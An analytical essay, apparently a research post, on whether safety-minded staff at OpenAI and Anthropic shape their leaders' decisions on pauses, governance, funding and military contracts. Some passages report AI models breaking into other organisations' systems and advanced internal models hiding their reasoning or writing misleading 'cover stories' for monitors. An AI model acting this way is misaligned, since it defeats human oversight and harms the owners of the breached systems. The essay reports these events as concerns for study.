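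The people who ran those tests influenced the decision, but OpenAI has not publicly credited anyone with arguing for it. The news also came a day before OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. Of the five decisions, this one probably left leaders the most choice, since they could have tried to release the model with tighter restrictions. An internal argument could therefore have mattered more here than in the emergency pauses, though there is no public record of one.

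### Whether staff caused these decisions

Staff forced a pause only if leaders would have refused it without the threat of resignations or public criticism. The evidence that they would have refused is circumstantial. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on pacing, senior safety staff had left, and an investor told Curi that chief executives needed to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. But the petition did not ask OpenAI to stop anything, and no evidence comparable to the Slack messages about Greg Brockman's donation has appeared for any of these pauses.

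The months before the break-in suggest that objections alone were not enough. Executives had reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warning that tests were poorly monitored. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to fix the same problem. Worried staff were there before and after, so their presence alone can't explain the change. But the break-in may have made their warnings more persuasive and their threats to leave more believable, in which case both the staff and the break-in mattered.

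The effect of staff pressure is also hard to separate from the effect of the evidence that alarmed everyone. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June as models became more persistent and more capable in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that he was relying on personal contacts. If he is right, the same test results could have made employees object and executives pause, without the objections influencing the executives.

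If there was an 80% chance that Altman would have ordered the August pause even if every employee had kept quiet, staff pressure could have raised the chance of a pause by at most 20 percentage points. Nobody knows the real chance that he would have paused anyway, but a break-in at another company, a written rule and a coming share sale all suggest that it was high. It was probably even higher for the September pause.

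The evidence that staff supplied the information behind these decisions is much better. Employees tested Astra, examined the long-running model's sessions and investigated the break-in. Without this work, leaders would have had less reason to stop and no list of faults to repair.

But a lab needs competent testers and security engineers for this, whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Risk-aware staff may look harder for problems, or keep investigating when a colleague would accept an easy explanation. There is no public evidence that this changed the outcome in any of the five cases.

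### Employees who fear the next models

The debate inside the labs continued after the pauses. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

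The sources were worried about control, and said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Staff who understood what could happen if these models were released told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That is relevant but doesn't answer the fear, because a requirement is shown to work only when it holds back a model that would have made money. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI will hold back such a model, at least when its safeguards had just failed in public.

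Mills does not say how many of her sources were employees or how many worked on capabilities, and two dozen people can't represent two companies with thousands of staff. Her report came after all five decisions, so it can't show what caused them, but it suggests that some staff considered the pauses inadequate.

One proposal under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the labs and sell only limited services based on them. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not protect anyone from the models themselves. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

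Members of Congress responded quickly to the article. Representative Greg Casar wrote that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

### Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the whole industry agree on when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested comparing labs' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He leads capabilities research and had signed the July petition, so he is one of the clearest examples of a risk-aware person in charge.

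To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 is equivalent to choosing between about two.

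GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics at scores below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also thinks that AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

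He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objected that the scores are not comparable between labs. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a sentence with the same total loss of 9, the one that splits it into 10 tokens scores 0.9 per token, while the one that splits it into 12 scores 0.75 and looks much closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character would remove this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on a test set.

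Pachocki acknowledged that comparison is difficult and listed other weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. The most serious is that perplexity leaves out gains from written reasoning. A lab could stay within the limit while reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, made its model much more capable and dangerous. OpenAI's pauses in August and September mainly concerned that stage, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have triggered them. The "other measurements" in his proposal would have to trigger such pauses.

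Publishing the scores had a drawback for OpenAI, since it showed competitors how far the company had got. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who praised the disclosure. The employee thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because labs keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing.

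Staff below Pachocki may have influenced the proposal. He belonged to the Slack channel where Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had posted a plan for avoiding models with unreadable reasoning. Both proposals address monitoring, but the dismissed researchers wanted OpenAI to keep models' reasoning readable, while Pachocki expects current forms of monitoring to get worse and wants a replacement before labs go further. He left the first limit for the industry to set, so OpenAI has not promised to stop at 0.7 if its rivals continue.

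## Anthropic's staff and its leaders' decisions

Jakub Pachocki shares many of his employees' fears about the next models. At Anthropic, the founders, who still run the company, also share many of their employees' fears. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern.

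Anthropic told investors that its mission was a competitive advantage because it helped attract talented people, according to Newmoney's Greek article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. If risk-aware staff make any lab's decisions safer, they should do so at Anthropic, where there are many of them and the leaders already take the danger seriously.

But this agreement makes staff influence hard to detect. If staff and leaders at a lab want the same thing in nine decisions out of ten, staff will get their way in those nine even if leaders ignore them. Staff influence at Anthropic can therefore be detected only in the few decisions where staff and leaders wanted different things.

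### Reports, meetings and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also leads its scientific research. That month's version of the policy promised to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about the officer himself to a director. An engineer who thinks Kaplan's own research breaks the policy should therefore be able to go to a director instead. But she can't use the channel to argue that the policy is too weak.

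Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he addresses the whole company every two weeks from a three- or four-page document and responds to employees' questions in a Slack channel. This probably shortens the third step of the five-step chain, because an engineer can raise her concern with the chief executive without going through several managers. But Amodei chooses most of the topics and speaks first, so the meetings may change employees' opinions more than his.

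The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than any employee. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes its original design. Five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, run it for a stated purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions, and through a special share they were to elect one of the company's five directors at first and eventually a majority.

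Staff can't elect or remove the trustees, who choose their own successors. An engineer could try to persuade a trustee, but the trustee would have no obligation to her. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to act through the directors it appoints, and they could face the problem OpenAI's board faced in November 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Employees who admire Amodei could therefore make it harder for the Trust to check him.

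Before the prospectus appeared, outsiders disagreed about how secure the Trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a reading of the company's charter, concluded that Anthropic could not strip the Trust of its power while the Trust held its special share. Fortune (2026) still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

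### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus sets out five classes of stock, so someone who owns a large part of Anthropic does not necessarily have much control over it.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
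| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | No votes, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Any four of the seven can decide how the Class F vote is cast, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Several of the seven, including Kaplan and Tom Brown, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. People with a background in capabilities who fear a catastrophe therefore have much formal power at Anthropic. But they have it as founders, and the prospectus gives no such power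 to Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder.

The founders also have some influence over the Trust's board majority. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee has to agree. The founders will probably control that committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, will sit on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

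Class E gives Anthropic's employees a vote as employees, which employees at other labs lack. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. By his reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them.

The employees' vote is therefore more of a check on the Trust than on Amodei. But if the founders needed that vote to overrule the Trust, employees could protect the Trust by refusing, which might be the most useful formal power that staff have at any frontier lab. The pledging rule favours people who received large stakes early and promised much of them away, many of whom probably joined because they were worried about AI. None of the published descriptions suggests that Class E holders can vote on whether to train or release a model.

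The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. An engineer who reached these people with a technical objection might still have trouble explaining it to them.

Anthropic's spending commitments could make a long pause very expensive. It has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. During a pause, Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, but it would still have to pay for them. The more expensive a delay is, the more staff would have to threaten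 to resign to persuade leaders to accept it.

The listing makes it easier for employees who can sell their shares to leave, and the hope of a future listing no longer ties them to the company. However, the value of the shares they still hold now changes daily with the news. On 24 November, when Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK. The article may not have caused the fall, but an engineer considering a public warning could reasonably expect it to make her colleagues poorer.

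A capabilities engineer may also have gained some legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law from 2002, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic has now described its safety practices to investors, so the act might protect an engineer whom California's SB 53 does not cover if she reports that one of those descriptions is false. It would not help her if the company had described a dangerous plan accurately.

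After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not speed up the training and release of models until it was confident enough in their safety, and that it would not yield to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). But Anthropic had conceded in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. He says Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

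### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. It kept the model for safety research and did not release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress by demonstrating new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when doing so would demonstrate fewer new capabilities. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that holding back was probably the right decision, but not a clear-cut one.

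Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude may have lost it the lead in consumer chatbots. This is good evidence that leaders who fear a race will sometimes risk a commercial advantage to avoid starting one. It is poor evidence that employees can make them do so, because there is no public record of staff and founders arguing over Claude, and the founders had already left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful.

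The decision also lasted less than a year. Anthropic had reason to hold back only while it was ahead of what the public could already use, and a competitor ended that lead.

### Investment from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published a Slack memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had turned down Saudi money the year before, citing national security, and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI.

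Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". His main reason for seeking it was that the region had enormous amounts of capital and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wanted investors who would get a financial return but no control over the company. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

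WIRED published no replies from employees, so their opinions are unknown. Amodei evidently expected some to object, since he spent much of the memo answering objections. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead a much larger round in February 2026.

If many employees did object, the decision went against them. They may still have affected the terms, because a chief executive who has to defend a deal to thousands of idealistic colleagues has a reason to keep foreign governments off the board. Anthropic would also have had commercial and political reasons to do that. The memo shows that Amodei felt he owed his staff an explanation, but not that he needed their consent.

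### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay only under narrower conditions, including clear evidence that no competitor was close.

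Kaplan told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead, and that promises by one company alone no longer made sense. In exchange, Anthropic offered more openness, with public plans for its safety work and regular Risk Reports. A developer that honestly reports a danger may do more good than one that makes a strict promise it would abandon under pressure. But Anthropic gave up its promise just as its models were approaching the capabilities the promise covered.

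Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He is a clear example of a risk-aware employee, because he spent years funding work on catastrophic risk from AI before he joined. He is not a typical one, though, because he is married to Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky's concern passed through all five steps of the chain and led to a weaker pledge. He thought the old version led to bad decisions about where to spend effort, and he may be right. Still, arguments for staffing labs with worried people usually assume that they will push for more restraint, when someone just as worried that a careless competitor will win the race can push for less.

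Opposition from other staff is hard to find. Mrinank Sharma, a safeguards researcher, had resigned about two weeks earlier to pursue poetry. He wrote of constant pressure inside the organisation to set aside what matters most, but he did not mention the policy. Anthropic's staff did not resign en masse or publish a letter defending the old promise.

The change also made the formal channel for staff to report concerns less useful. Under the first policy, an engineer could have reported that a training run was continuing without the required safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic could acknowledge the same danger in a Risk Report and continue the run, so the engineer would have to show that the report was inaccurate or that the company had skipped a procedure.

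### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It then refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

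In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court left the designation in place, and Anthropic is seeking a new hearing before the full court.

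Few companies have taken a risk comparable to Anthropic's over how a government uses their products. The contract was worth less than 1% of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September. The designation could cost far more. Anthropic told investors that it might lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The company also warned that its opinions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

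Amodei led the February refusal and his employees seem to have supported him, so it does not show that staff constrained anyone. The later negotiations are more informative. Curi reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. If so, staff made it harder for leaders to get an agreement they wanted, a disagreement that can reveal staff influence.

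Curi covers the episode in one sentence and does not name the researchers, say whether they worked on capabilities or safety, or describe what they objected to. They may have threatened to leave over particular terms, in which case staff would have constrained their leaders on purpose. Or their posts on X may have annoyed officials whom Amodei was trying to win over, which would only have made the negotiation go worse. The government's hostility and the court case could also explain why the two sides had such difficulty.

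A leaked memo to Anthropic's staff suggests why Amodei might have listened to them. OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon while Anthropic was refusing. In the memo, which The Information obtained in March, Amodei attacked that agreement and wrote that his main worry was whether OpenAI's employees would believe their company's account of it. He treated the opinion of a rival's researchers as worth competing for, and he presumably cares at least as much about his own researchers' opinion.

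### After the incidents of July 2026

When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, it did not immediately stop training. In mid-August, while OpenAI was halting much of its reinforcement learning, Anthropic announced that it saw no need to pause. But by the end of the month it had suspended cybersecurity evaluations by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

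A later delay affected pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that the company had put off pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, but did not name the model or say how long the delay had lasted. Improving security before training a model is safer if it makes the finished weights harder to steal or keeps the model from escaping during development. Anthropic mentioned the delay while responding to employees' fear that executives would choose profits over safety, so it had a reason to present the delay favourably.

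This decision bears directly on the claim about capabilities staff, because engineers who worked on pretraining must have known about it and may have asked for it. It is equally possible that a security team asked for the delay and the pretraining engineers complained about it. Anthropic has not said who proposed the delay or whether anyone resisted it.

Staff and leaders clearly differed over a larger pause. Some employees at the labs requested one in September, and executives did not grant it. Anthropic's narrow pauses dealt with known faults in security and testing. Its leaders have kept to the prospectus's position that the industry must slow the general pace of development together.

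### The case that staff constrain Anthropic's leaders

Looking careless would hurt a company that recruits people by promising to be careful, so its leaders may hold back because they expect staff to object. In that case nobody has to object, and there is no objection on record. Anthropic's prospectus gives this idea some support. The company warned investors that straying from its mission could damage the culture on which its success depends, and named competitive pressure, senior departures and fast growth as possible causes.

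The warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers list almost every imaginable problem in such documents to protect a company from lawsuits. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks. But the underlying point is reasonable. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and earned roughly $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, according to thezvi. Losing even fifty irreplaceable researchers would probably hurt it more than losing the Pentagon contract did.

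Anthropic also tolerates a lot of open alarm from its staff. Evan Hubinger kept his job after publicly endorsing Jacob Coxon's warning. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks later, though for alleged misconduct and not for their opinions. Employees who can speak this freely should find it easier to learn who agrees with them and to organise a joint demand.

However, Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone is close to Amodei's, so Amodei needs little tolerance for dissent to employ him. A better test would be an employee who publicly opposed a particular release that Amodei wanted and stayed at the company, but no such case is publicly known.

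### The case that they do not

Anthropic's leaders have made several choices that risk-aware staff had reason to dislike. They took money from the Gulf, withdrew the promise to pause, and kept building more capable models after saying that progress had become dangerously fast. If staff could make leaders face serious consequences for such choices, they had an obvious occasion to do so when leaders withdrew the promise to pause. Yet Anthropic continued to grow, and people kept joining, partly because of its reputation for safety.

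Some employees may have agreed with these choices, but trust in the leaders could also have kept people from examining the choices closely. An engineer who distrusts her chief executive will want to see the test results herself. One who believes he fears extinction as much as she does may assume he has already considered her objection and has a good answer. That assumption affects the second step of the chain, where she decides whether to speak, and an anonymous hotline would not change it.

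Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argues that staff should not extend this trust. In *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025), he asked people who advance general capabilities there to consider stopping or to press the company for stronger governance. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, sets out several of his complaints:

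- Anthropic has never specified how it would decide to stop scaling.
- Its board and the Trust are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.
- At least one director whom the Trust appointed has no visible focus on extinction risk.
- Fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

Samin also cites the non-disparagement clauses in Anthropic's old severance agreements. A co-founder described the agreements as ambiguous, but former employees said the clauses were explicit. Anthropic dropped the clauses only after a similar practice at OpenAI caused a scandal. The dispute is one of the few cases in which former employees could check a leader's public statement against a document they had seen, and some thought the statement was false.

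The prospectus answers part of Samin's criticism. The Trust does elect a majority of the board, and ordinary investors can't outvote the founders. But the structure it describes also gives the founders more power than they had when Samin wrote, so the company's safety now depends even more on whether those seven people deserve trust.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite sharing some of Samin's doubts. When he announced his move in 2025, he wrote that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He did not think any private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone else. He wanted the particular job, and he also gave weight to the argument that a careful company at the frontier can do useful safety research and influence other labs and governments.

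Samin's criticism matters less for Carlsmith than for most of his colleagues. Even if Amodei ignored everything Carlsmith said about strategy, Carlsmith's work on Claude's character might still make the model safer. A pretraining engineer who justifies her job by her influence over leaders has no comparable safety work to point to, so Samin's question about whether anything binds the leaders is close to decisive for her. She can reply that Amodei's judgement is better than his rivals', but that would be an equally good reason to help him win if he never listened to her.

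### Evidence that would help to settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a documented case in which Anthropic's leaders decided to train or release a model, staff objected, and the leaders changed the plan because of the objections. OpenAI's Slack messages about Greg Brockman's donation are close to this kind of evidence, but they concern a political decision. Nothing similar about a model has leaked from Anthropic. There may have been no such reversals, or employees who got what they wanted may have seen no reason to talk to a journalist.

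Outsiders also don't know how many anonymous reports staff have made about the scaling policy, or what the company did about them. Publishing a yearly count of the reports, and of how many led to a change, would reveal very little that a competitor could use. The Trust could also publish how often it has questioned a decision. If trustees never disagree with Amodei, they may have found nothing to object to, or they may not be looking closely enough.

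Nobody has published a survey of Anthropic's employees either. About a tenth of them signed the July petition on pacing, but Amodei signed it too, so their signatures don't show disagreement with him. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they supported version 3.0 of the policy, whether they would have delayed a particular model, and whether they kept quiet about a concern during the past year. The answers from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams would be especially useful if the company reported them separately.

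The listing may eventually produce some evidence of this kind, because American companies with listed shares must disclose the results of shareholder votes within days. If Anthropic ever asks its Class E holders to vote on a proposal from the founders, outsiders could see for the first time how many employees oppose one.
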